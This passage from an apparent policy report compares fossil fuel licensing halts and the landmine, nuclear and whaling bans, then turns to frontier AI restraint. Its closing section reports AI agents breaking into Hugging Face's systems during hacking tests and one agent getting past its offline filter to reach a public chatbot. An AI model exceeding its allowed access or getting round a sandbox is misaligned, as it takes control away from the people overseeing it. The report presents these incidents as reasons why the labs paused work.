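| 26 November 2025 | PetroTim and Timor Gap | Parts of four municipalities | Direct award |
| 5 March 2026 | ETO (Timor-Leste) | 1,187 km² on land | Bidding round |

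Timor-Leste's government can offer a partial defence for three of the four contracts, which completed a bidding round whose winners it had announced in April 2022, seventeen months before its own endorsement. But Petro's government in Colombia honoured only contracts that were already signed and refused to add more. By that standard all four count as new, because none had been signed before the endorsement. Eni's contract came twelve days after Ramos-Horta sat beside Petro in Dubai to celebrate Colombia's endorsement.

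The defence does not cover the contract with PetroTim, a newly formed Timorese company. The government had reserved the area for Timor Gap since 2015, and in 2025 it chose PetroTim as operator without a tender. The two companies must drill an exploration well in the third year, according to *Public Announcement Production Sharing Contract (PSC) -TL-OT-25-24* (2025) by ANP, the petroleum regulator. ANP called the contract a "remarkable achievement".

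Timor-Leste is pursuing other oil and gas projects too. In January 2026 ANP and Timor Gap agreed to study uncontracted offshore basins with Malaysia's Petronas. In March the authorities licensed a test well at Chuditch, another gas prospect. La'o Hamutuk reports that Timor Gap expects two small oil fields, Kuda Tasi and Jahal, to start producing by early 2028. The national news agency, Tatoli (2025), reported that the petroleum minister, Francisco da Costa Monteiro, welcomed Eni's exploration budget as a sign of confidence in the country's ability to "develop its energy sector".

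### Endorsing while drilling

At the Dubai event, Ramos-Horta openly described Timor-Leste as "a country dependent on oil and gas development" and said a transition would need "predictable, considerable financial support" from the nations that had gained most from fossil fuels. Anything less, he said, amounted to "crocodile tears" (Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative). This means Timor-Leste would stop drilling as part of an agreement that paid it to stop, but will continue until then.

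Timor-Leste can consistently call for a shared limit on fossil fuels while planning to develop Greater Sunrise. A citizen can likewise campaign for higher taxes without sending the treasury a voluntary cheque, because a tax would raise money from everyone. If Timor-Leste acted on its own and gave up Greater Sunrise, Qatar or Australia could sell gas to the same customers, and the Timorese state would still run out of money. The position can also be defended as fair, because Australia and Norway grew rich on their fields first, and Timor-Leste is much poorer than either.

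But a government that never intended to stop could say the same thing, since it could reject any offer as too small. Timor-Leste could make its condition easier to test by naming a price for Greater Sunrise, as Ecuador did for Yasuní. It could also stop offering areas where nobody has found oil or gas yet, which would cost it little in the near term. It has done neither, so its endorsement shows that it would like a funded treaty but provides little evidence of what it would give up to get one.

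The split between president and government only partly explains this. President Ramos-Horta endorsed the treaty but does not award petroleum contracts, because the prime minister's cabinet controls petroleum policy in Timor-Leste. But Ramos-Horta also supports Greater Sunrise. Less than two weeks before Woodside's exit, he told Australian media that the first agreements could be ready early in 2027.

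Ghana joined in November 2026 for similar reasons and also plans to keep drilling. Its environment minister, Zanetor Agyeman-Rawlings, said Ghana supports the treaty so that developing nations have the means to make the transition, Head Topics reported. In June 2025, the government agreed with Tullow Oil and its partners to extend the licences for Jubilee and TEN, Ghana's oldest offshore fields, to 2040. The plan includes up to 20 more wells at Jubilee and up to $2 billion of investment. The state oil company also hopes to drill in the Voltaian Basin, a large inland area that has never produced oil. A treaty that banned only new fields might allow the wells at Jubilee, but it would rule out a new field in the Voltaian Basin unless it exempted poorer countries.

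### Denmark's cross-party agreement

Denmark was the largest oil producer in the European Union when, on 3 December 2020, its Social Democratic government agreed with parties of the left and right to cancel the country's eighth licensing round, hold no further rounds, and end all extraction by 2050. Companies kept their existing licences, and the agreement still allowed some small awards next to existing fields. Parliament later wrote the end date into the law on the use of the subsoil.

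Denmark's climate ministry estimated that the decision would cost the state 13 billion kroner (about $2.1 billion), but warned that the figure was uncertain. That is roughly 0.6% of one year's GDP, or 2,200 kroner per inhabitant, and it would be spread over decades.

Denmark had little oil left to attract companies. Output had fallen by about four fifths since its peak in 2004, although part of the fall was temporary because Tyra, the country's main gas hub, had closed for rebuilding in 2019. The French company Total had withdrawn from the eighth round two months before the decision, leaving a single applicant. The 2050 deadline was also less strict than it seemed, because the concession that covers most of Denmark's producing fields was due to expire in 2042. For those fields, the deadline matters only if the government would have extended the concession by more than eight years.

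The agreement's durability is more impressive than its cost. Danish parties treat broad agreements like this one as binding on every signatory, and a party that wants to leave is expected to tell voters before an election. The signatories included Venstre, then the largest centre-right party. When Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, Danish politicians called for more North Sea gas, but from existing fields, one of which, Tyra, restarted in 2024. The ban on licensing rounds survived both the energy crisis and the 2022 election. Any likely Danish government will include parties that signed the agreement, so an opponent of the policy would first have to persuade its own partners.

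Denmark and Costa Rica founded the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance in 2021 for governments that set an end date for their own production. Denmark has not endorsed the fossil fuel treaty, though it already does much of what the treaty would require.

### New Zealand's ban and its repeal

In New Zealand, Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government announced in April 2018 that it would issue no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. Parliament passed the policy into law that November. The act also closed most of the land to new exploration, leaving open only the onshore part of Taranaki, the region where the country's producing fields lie. As in Colombia, existing permits stayed valid. The Austrian company OMV used one to drill a well off the far south in 2020 but found no oil or gas it could sell.

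Officials found it very hard to estimate the ban's cost. The business ministry's central estimate was NZ$7.9 billion in lost public revenue by 2050, about 2.6% of one year's GDP, but the range was NZ$1.2 billion to NZ$23.5 billion, mostly because of uncertainty about the geology. New Zealand had found no large gas field since Pohokura in 2000, so the most likely result of more exploration was modest, but one big discovery in deep water would have been worth a great deal. Economists commissioned by the industry estimated the loss to the whole economy at NZ$28 billion. That figure measures GDP rather than public revenue, so the gap between the two estimates overstates how much their assumptions differ.

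A coalition led by the National Party took office in November 2023 with a promise to lift the ban. Its argument became more persuasive in the winter of 2024, when gas output was falling faster than forecast, hydroelectric lakes were low, and wholesale electricity prices soared in August. Ministers said the ban had frightened investors away, even from existing fields. Parliament repealed the ban on 31 July 2025 by 68 votes to 54.

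The ban itself can hardly have caused the shortage. Even Pohokura, which is close to shore, took six years from discovery to production, and a company with a new permit in 2019 would first have had to find a field. The claim about investors is more plausible, because a company deciding whether to drill more wells in an old field also considers whether the government wants the industry to survive. The same two arguments came up in the debate over Colombia's halt.

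Permit applications reopened in September 2025, but none of the international companies that had given up offshore permits seems to have committed to drilling there again. The government had expected some reluctance and set aside NZ$200 million to buy minority stakes in new gas fields, sharing the risk with investors. Labour voted against the repeal fifteen months before the next election. An investor who needs a decade to find and develop a field has to consider what the next two or three governments will do.

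This suggests that a ban can still deter companies to some extent after its repeal, because they remember that it happened once. They may also have stayed away because they expect to find little gas. The two explanations are harder to separate because interest in offshore permits had already faded before 2018, after oil prices fell in 2014.

### Britain's exceptions

Britain is a tougher test of producer restraint because its oil and gas industry is several times larger than Denmark's or New Zealand's and companies still wanted licences. Britain's last licensing round, which the Conservative government opened in 2022, drew 115 bids from 76 companies, whereas Denmark's cancelled round had one bidder left.

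Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to issue no licences to explore new fields and not to revoke existing ones. It argued that more licences would not lower energy bills, since companies sell North Sea oil and gas at international prices. When the government confirmed the policy in November 2025, it added an exception for "tiebacks", which are wells connected to an existing platform. The exception protects jobs and makes use of pipelines that would otherwise close early, but it also lets companies apply to drill in unlicensed areas next to their fields, provided they do not have to explore first.

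The larger gap in the ministers' promise is that it does not cover discoveries companies already hold under licence. Ministers could approve Rosebank, the largest undeveloped oil field in British waters, without breaking it. Rosebank contains about 300 million barrels, over three times the middle estimate of what companies would have found under the contracts Colombia did not sign.

British oil output has fallen by about four fifths since 1999, much as Denmark's has since 2004, but British parties have not reached an agreement like Denmark's. The previous Conservative government tried to require a licensing round every year, but its bill lapsed when the 2024 election was called. The Conservatives and Reform UK both want to resume licensing. Higher oil prices in 2026 strengthened their case, although no new exploration round seems to have opened. The next election is due by August 2029. If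 either party wins, the halt to licensing will probably end, and quickly unless Parliament has written it into law by then.

### How long the policies last

| | Oil and gas in public revenue when it stopped | State of the fields | Legal form | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | About 10%, including coal | Oil output down by over a quarter since 2015 | None | Four years; ended by the next government |
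| New Zealand | Under 1% | Oil output more than halved since 2008 | Statute | Seven years; repealed by opponents |
| Denmark | Under 1% | Oil output down by about four fifths since 2004 | Cross-party agreement, then statute | In force since 2020 |
| Britain | Under 1% | Oil output down by about four fifths since 1999 | Government policy | In force since 2024; no change of government yet |

New Zealand and Colombia show fairly well that a statute can delay a policy's reversal, though New Zealand's did not prevent it. De la Espriella ended Colombia's halt, which had no statute behind it, seven weeks after taking office. New Zealand's coalition needed twenty months, even though it had a majority and had campaigned on repeal. The statute therefore delayed the reversal by well over a year, during which no company could obtain a new offshore permit.

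Denmark's policy has lasted because the main opposition parties had agreed to it. They may have agreed because it would lose the state little money, so the Danish case is not evidence that a cross-party deal would hold where much more money is at stake. A small loss of revenue is also not enough to make a ban last. Oil and gas mattered about as little to New Zealand's treasury as to Denmark's, yet the first government that opposed New Zealand's ban ended it. Gas supply probably explains the difference. New Zealand has no pipeline or terminal for importing gas, so falling output at home quickly led to high prices and factory closures, whereas Denmark could import gas from its neighbours while the Tyra gas field was shut.

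When a government stops exploration, few voters notice the missing revenue, but ageing fields can cause a shortage at any time, and opponents will blame the ban. Petro and Ardern both left their successors with that argument. Securing another source of energy first would not have reduced the lost revenue, but it would have removed opponents' most effective complaint.

### Whether countries stop only when little is left

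Most of the evidence suggests that countries restrict oil and gas production when they have little revenue to lose. Denmark, Britain and New Zealand all restricted new licensing when oil and gas supplied less than 1% of public revenue and their best fields were in decline. France and Ireland, which passed similar laws in 2017 and 2021, produced even less. Colombia is the only country here that risked a large share of its public revenue, and its policy lasted the shortest time.

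But the age of a country's fields alone does not reliably predict whether its government will stop exploring. Timor-Leste's fields had stopped producing, which made its government keener to find new ones. Norway's oil output peaked in 2001, yet it still offers companies new areas to explore every year. Unlike Timor-Leste and Norway, Denmark and Britain can pay for public services without oil and gas. A government whose fields are running dry may stop exploring if it has other income, but may search harder if it has none.

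Denmark, Britain and New Zealand are also rich and well governed, like the early members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, so the effects of wealth and low dependence are hard to separate. Greenland fits this pattern somewhat less well. It is small and relies heavily on Danish grants, and it stopped issuing exploration licences in 2021 even though American geologists had estimated that 17.5 billion barrels of oil might lie off its coasts. But decades of exploration had produced no commercial find, and drilling among icebergs is expensive, so the oil may have been worth very little to Greenland.

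Denmark and New Zealand had little left to lose, but they still gave something up. Official estimates of their losses are larger, as a share of GDP, than the 0.05% in the middle case for Colombia's four-year delay. Those estimates cover a permanent end to new exploration, and the officials used their own assumptions about discoveries and prices, so the figures cannot be used to rank the three countries' sacrifices. They do show that a rich country can give up a meaningful sum without much strain on its budget, whereas even a small loss is hard on a government that is already short of money.

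For a producer deciding whether to follow another country in giving up oil and gas revenue, how hard the loss is for that country to absorb matters as much as its size. Saudi Arabia would learn little about its own prospects from a country that could replace its oil revenue with a minor tax rise. Other producers would learn most from Norway's decision, because Norway is rich enough to stop producing but still earns enough from oil and gas to feel the loss. It has neither endorsed the treaty nor stopped production.

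## How bans led by non-owners fared for landmines, nuclear weapons and whaling

Large oil producers have so far ignored a treaty campaign led by countries with little oil. Supporters expect this to change as more countries join, and they often cite the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which middle-sized states started and most of the world eventually joined. Two other bans test the same hope. In 1982, countries that did not hunt whales outvoted those that did and banned commercial whaling, and in 2017, countries without nuclear weapons wrote a treaty banning them.

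### The tipping point and the critical states

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink published what became the standard account of how new norms of behaviour spread among states. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. If enough do, the norm reaches a tipping point, after which other governments adopt it quickly, even without pressure from their own citizens. They do so because they want other states to accept them as respectable and because their leaders want to be well thought of. Eventually the norm may become so ordinary that nobody debates it, though many norms never get that far.

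Finnemore and Sikkink concluded from earlier studies that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of countries have adopted it. One of their examples was women's suffrage. American campaigners met at Seneca Falls in 1848, but it took until 1930 for twenty countries, about a third of the total at the time, to give women the vote. Some 48 countries did so in the next twenty years.

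On this account, a norm needs enough supporters, and some of them must be critical states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that a state that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them, unlike Britain and France, which both produced mines. Moral standing can also make a state critical, as it did for South Africa under Nelson Mandela. But a norm does not need every critical state, and the landmine ban spread even though the United States refused to join.

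Finnemore and Sikkink counted 60 states, about a third of all states, behind the landmine ban by May 1997. Britain and France began supporting it in the middle of that year. Roughly 124 states signed the treaty in December, and it reached the 40 ratifications it needed only in September 1998. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that 124 states ratified it in December, but the error hardly affects their argument, since a signature was also a public commitment.

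The order of events does not show that the first sixty states changed British or French policy. Both countries elected new governments in May and June 1997, and the British Labour Party had promised a ban in its manifesto. France had already halted exports in 1993 and production in 1995. The sixty also included former producers such as Belgium and South Africa, so some of the landmine campaign's early members had something to give up.

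The one-third figure deserves some caution too. Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had explained why norms tip or could predict when one would. Much of the evidence came from norms that had succeeded. And even if norms rarely tip before a third of states support them, that much support may not be enough to tip them.

| Ban | States in support | Share of all states | Owners among them |
|---|---|---|---|
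| Landmines, May 1997 | 60 | About 32% | Former producers; Britain and France soon after |
| Nuclear weapons, November 2026 | 75 | 38% | None |
| New fossil fuel extraction, November 2026 | 30 | 15% | Small producers, and perhaps Colombia |

The fossil fuel treaty would need about 36 more supporters to reach a third of states, but if Finnemore and Sikkink are right, adding 36 countries without oil would still not be enough.

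### What the landmine treaty changed

The landmine treaty forbids its members to use, stockpile, make or transfer antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. It does not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles. Members must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report by the campaign that promoted the ban.

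Several early members of the landmine ban gave up weapons that their armies used and their companies sold. Italy and Belgium had been among the main exporters. The loss was mostly military, since a simple mine cost as little as $3 and no treasury depended on mine sales the way some depend on oil.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and the two Koreas never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Some non-members' armed forces keep considerable stockpiles of these mines, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

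Landmine production still fell a long way. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, but by 2024 only about a dozen still made them or reserved the right to, all of them outside the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Open trade between governments had almost stopped by the late 1990s, and Russia, China and the United States all announced limits on their exports. The American limit came first, when Congress banned exports in 1992, which suggests that at least one large owner had begun restricting mines before there was a treaty to put pressure on it.

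Landmine use changed less reliably. India and Pakistan mined their border during a stand-off in 2001 and 2002. In the early 2010s only a handful of governments laid new mines in any given year, but Russia has laid them across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Iran, Myanmar and North Korea have also used mines recently, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). None of these six countries belongs to the treaty.

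Landmines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 3,500 people in 2013, the fewest since records began in 1999. The number had risen to 6,929 by 2025, the highest since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). These figures are a poor measure of new use because old mines keep exploding. In Myanmar, which had 1,891 casualties in 2025, both the army and its opponents are still laying mines. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reported that Syria's 1,602 casualties were over 50% more than in 2024, mainly because people were returning to mined land after the war.

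### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On 1 December 2025 the Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members and 31 states remained outside it, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had given notice of withdrawal in June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each left six months after giving notice, the last in February 2026. No country had withdrawn before. Lebanon joined in the meantime, which brought the total to 162.

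All five countries that left the treaty are near Russia, and they cited the "security situation in our region". Finland and Poland hesitated for years before joining in 2012. Each destroyed about a million mines, Poland mostly before it joined and Finland afterwards. Finland plans to start producing a million new ones in 2028, and Poland wants almost 15 million from its own manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies. Lithuania is discussing production with Poland and Ukraine, according to Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026).

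The five states gave up little by belonging to the treaty while a land invasion seemed unlikely. Once an invasion seemed possible, their governments decided they were giving up too much, and their parliaments readily agreed. Finland's voted 157 to 18 to leave. This is fairly strong evidence that these five had joined mainly because they were already willing to do without landmines, and that the treaty did little to constrain them. But Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in, and Lebanon joined during a conflict.

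The landmine treaty slowed the states that left it. They needed parliamentary approval, then had to wait six months, and they had no old mines in storage. Finland will begin production about three years after giving notice of withdrawal. A promise to stop making mines would have ended the day Finland left, but Finland still has to spend time and money replacing the stockpile it destroyed.

Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International argues that Poland left the treaty for an unproven benefit. The government cited Ukraine's experience, he said, but presented no data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian troops. He may be right about the mines, but a government that thinks it may soon be invaded is unlikely to wait for good data before it rearms.

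Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow. It has made and used antipersonnel mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped from drones, and in late 2024 the United States agreed to send it more. Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object to the suspension, according to Counter-IED Report's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025), but this did not change Ukraine's policy.

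### The nuclear ban treaty

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, with only the Netherlands against. The treaty bans members from developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021 and now has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, as Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) notes. Japan, South Korea and the NATO members, all of which rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence, have not joined either.

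Members gave up very little by joining the nuclear ban treaty. Nearly all had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which allows five states to keep theirs for the time being. Two members had given up weapons, but they did so more than twenty years before the ban treaty existed. South Africa dismantled six bombs of its own around 1990, and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons left on its territory, which Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference* describes as the world's fourth-largest arsenal.

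The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The institute had counted about 14,900 in early 2017. The total fell mostly because Russia and the United States dismantled warheads they had already retired, and China's arsenal more than doubled over the same period. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no successor. In May, governments reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a text for the third review in a row.

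The ban treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries that had not ratified the treaty to do so. The members planned to finish with an action plan for the next five years. They were still meeting on the morning of 4 December, the last day, according to ICAN, the campaign behind the treaty.

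The members' priorities were mostly things they could do without the nuclear powers. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* lists recruiting more members, helping victims, cleaning up test sites and working on ways to verify disarmament. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other countries tested nuclear weapons, are promoting a trust fund for victims and damaged land. This work can do some good even if no nuclear-armed state ever joins, but an agreed plan would not oblige those states to disarm.

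Supporters also hope that the treaty will turn the public against nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment with 1,333 people, published in 2020, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog tested how firm public support for the treaty was in Japan. They asked some respondents only whether Japan should join the ban. Others first read policy arguments against joining or messages meant to create social pressure against it. Among those who read no messages, about 75% favoured joining, 18% were opposed and 7% were undecided. Neither kind of message produced a majority against the treaty.

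The experiment shows that Japanese support for the ban is hard to reduce with arguments, but not that the treaty created that support. Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons dates from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, more than seventy years before the ban. Japan's government has not joined the treaty despite the 75% support, presumably because few voters choose a party on this issue. A similar experiment by the same three researchers, with 1,219 people in the United States, found that critical messages could reduce support for the ban there.

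In a Dutch survey published in 2021, Michal Onderco and colleagues found that people were much more willing for the Netherlands to join the nuclear weapons ban if nuclear-armed states and other NATO members joined too. Even people who support the ban may therefore want nuclear-armed states to join first.

### The whaling moratorium

Whaling countries created the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention to manage their own hunting. Any government could join, whether or not it hunted whales, and members could change catch limits by a three-quarters majority. Membership more than doubled between the late 1970s and 1982. Most of the new members had no whaling industry, and environmental groups had encouraged some of them to join.

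On 23 July 1982, the International Whaling Commission adopted a proposal from Seychelles to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s. The moratorium needed a three-quarters majority, not counting abstentions. It received 25 votes, one more than the 24 it needed, with 7 against and 5 abstentions. Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union, the main whaling nations, all voted against it.

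Many of the states in the majority had once hunted whales. Britain stopped in 1963 and Australia in 1978, after the industry had killed most of the large whales and cheaper products had replaced whale oil. These countries had already given up whaling, largely for commercial reasons, so they lost nothing by voting in 1982 for a moratorium that would end it elsewhere.

The vote alone could not stop the main whaling countries, because under the convention a member that formally objects to a new rule within 90 days does not have to follow it. Japan, Norway, the Soviet Union and Peru objected, though Peru soon withdrew its objection. Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object.

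The United States then used access to its fishing grounds and its market as leverage. One American law let the president ban fish imports from a country that undermined whale conservation. Another required the government to cut such a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half. Japan's catch off Alaska was worth far more than its whaling. In November 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and stop commercial whaling by 1988, and in return the United States did not apply the penalties. Conservation groups sued to force the government to apply them, but the Supreme Court rejected their case in 1986 by five votes to four.

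The threat soon lost its force because the United States was already transferring its fishing quotas to American boats, and by 1988 it had ended Japan's quota altogether. Japan had begun hunting whales in the Antarctic in 1987 under a rule that allows members to kill them for research, and it sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic programme at the time did not qualify as scientific research. Japan replaced it with a smaller one, left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

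Norway kept its objection but paused its commercial hunt after the 1987 season. When Norway resumed the hunt in 1993, the American government formally found that it was undermining the moratorium, but President Clinton imposed no sanctions. Norway has usually killed several hundred minke whales a year since then. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 on condition that the moratorium would not bind it permanently. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006. The only Icelandic company that hunts fin whales, which are much larger than minkes, did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because of weak demand in Japan.

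Commercial whalers killed more than 10,000 whales a year at the start of the 1980s, but fewer than 1,000 in most recent years. The decline was already well under way by 1982, and people in the whaling countries now eat much less whale meat. Still, such a large fall would have been unlikely if Japan and the Soviet Union had kept their objections and their fleets. Of the three bans, the whaling moratorium changed owners' behavior the most, and it was the only one that a large economy backed by threatening penalties.

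### Stigma

The landmine and nuclear campaigns both aimed to make the weapons shameful. Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that the landmine treaty changed how even powerful non-members behaved. The United States is probably the best example. Its forces used almost no antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, despite long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and in 2014 President Obama ruled them out everywhere except Korea.

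But owners may avoid a weapon because they do not need it. The Americans were fighting insurgents, most of whom were much worse equipped, and American patrols would have had to cross any ground they mined. India, Pakistan and Russia laid mines when they expected to face a conventional army. American presidents have also changed the policy, lifting the limits on mines in 2020, restoring them in 2022 and lifting them again in 2025.

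American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but the system that scatters them can also carry antipersonnel mines. Stigma seems to have made owners slower to use mines in marginal cases, but to have had little effect when they thought mines would win or prevent a battle.

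### Finance and allies

When private companies make a weapon, investors can put pressure on the states that own it. In January 2018, six months after states adopted the nuclear ban, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. The ban thus influenced an investor whose own government had voted against it. PAX, a Dutch peace group, and ICAN regularly count the financial institutions that invest in such companies, and found 287 in 2023 and 260 in early 2025.

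Over the same period, however, the shares and bonds held by the remaining investors rose from about $477 billion to $514 billion. When one fund sells, another buys, and the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimate that ordinary ethical divestment raises a company's cost of capital too little to affect its decisions. Nuclear weapon makers are also unusually hard to hurt through divestment, because governments pay for the weapons. Some investors also acted long before the treaty. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, began excluding nuclear weapon makers in 2006.

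The clearest case of a company giving up a banned weapon is Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, which release many small explosives over a wide area. Textron stopped making them in 2016, although the United States has not joined the 2008 treaty against them. Several European funds had refused to hold its shares, but Textron blamed the difficulty of getting American approval for foreign sales. The government had recently blocked deliveries to Saudi Arabia. The loss of customers therefore explains the decision better than the loss of shareholders.

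Allies can refuse an owner the practical help it needs. After Norway joined the landmine treaty, it required the United States to remove the antipersonnel mines it stored there, which it did in 2002. Germany and Japan had also joined, but they held that American mines on their territory were not under their control and let them stay. The three allies had much the same obligation but differed in how far they were willing to displease the United States.

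The nuclear ban has had less success with America's allies and partners. Sweden voted for it in 2017, but the American defence secretary, James Mattis, warned that joining would damage military cooperation. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign, and it joined NATO in 2024. The United States also wrote in 2020 to countries that had ratified the ban, urging them to withdraw. Germany and Norway sent observers to the treaty's meetings in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025.

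Campaigners reasonably infer from the nuclear powers' opposition that they take the treaty seriously, though a warning letter takes little effort and they may have wanted only to stop a small problem from growing. The pressure on Sweden worked in their favour because Sweden needed American protection more than the United States needed Sweden's approval.

### Markets and binding votes

In the late 1980s, Greenpeace organised a boycott of Iceland's fish, which made up most of the country's exports, because Iceland was killing whales for research. Restaurant chains and supermarkets in the United States and Germany cancelled orders worth tens of millions of dollars. Iceland ended the research hunt in 1989 and killed no whales for the next fourteen years.

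A boycott like this works when the owner earns far more from the threatened trade than from the banned activity. Iceland and Japan earned much less from whaling than from fishing, so both had good reason to give way. Saudi Arabia earns more from oil than from all its other exports combined, so its customers have little else to threaten. Small non-owners also rarely have a market large enough for a boycott to matter. Governments with a large enough market face some legal risk, because in 1991 an international trade panel ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna caught in nets that killed dolphins.

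Majority voting is the only route that gives small states as much say as large ones, as when Seychelles had the same vote as Japan. But voting works only in a body that the owners have joined and that can decide without their consent. The fossil fuel treaty's members cannot outvote countries that never sign it. The large producers belong to the UN climate convention, but it makes its main decisions by consensus.

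Owners can also recruit voters. Japan encouraged small Caribbean and Pacific states to join the whaling commission, and critics accused it of buying their votes with aid, which it denied. In 2006 Japan's side won a vote 33 to 32 on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. Lifting the moratorium would have needed three quarters of the votes, the same threshold the ban had narrowly met in 1982, so the declaration had no legal effect.

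Owners who lose a vote can still object, as Norway did, or leave, as Japan did. But leaving the International Whaling Commission did not restore all the whaling Japan had lost. When it withdrew, Japan ended its Antarctic hunts, which had depended on the whaling convention's research exemption.

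## What restraint costs the states and companies with frontier AI

Dozens of countries produce oil and nine have nuclear weapons, but only two clearly host frontier AI labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and their strongest foreign rivals, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, are Chinese. A slowdown in AI would therefore depend on a small number of decisions. The experience of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 gives some idea of what companies stand to lose from such decisions.

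### Two host states

Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable new models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese organisations and three from European ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The order has not changed since these figures were published. When OpenAI released a new model in November 2026, it compared the model's results with those of Anthropic's best, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

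Computing power is even more concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Their data covered only 10 to 20% of the total, so the shares are rough. The fuel shares below are for 2024 production.

| | Largest | Second largest | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputers | United States, 75% | China, 15% | 90% |
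| Coal | China, 52% | India, 12% | 64% |
| Gas | United States, 25% | Russia, 15% | 40% |
| Oil | United States, 21% | Saudi Arabia, 11% | 32% |

The ten largest oil producers pump only about three quarters of the world's oil, so no two governments could cover nearly all production with one agreement. The United States and China could do that for frontier AI development. But either could also prevent such an agreement, so both are critical states.

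Outside the United States and China, France comes closest to having a frontier AI developer. Mistral AI, based in Paris, trains its own large models, but they usually rank below the best American and Chinese ones. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but an American owner. British law therefore applies to many of the people who build a frontier model. Canada, Israel and South Korea have smaller developers. The United Arab Emirates is building very large data centres, mostly for American companies and with American chips.

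### What the labs paused

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI immediately stopped its advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let them resume case by case. It also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

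The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was its suspicion that Astra, its next model, could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human guidance. It confirmed this on 1 September. When OpenAI first announced a delay, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously slowed one of its own models over hacking risks.

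OpenAI's next pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline, and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the company had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, so it paused other work on its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested the repair.

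Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It said the model did not stay within users' limits well enough. Bloomberg's economists noted that it was better than its predecessor at difficult tasks but worse at respecting boundaries, according to etnet's *OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026).

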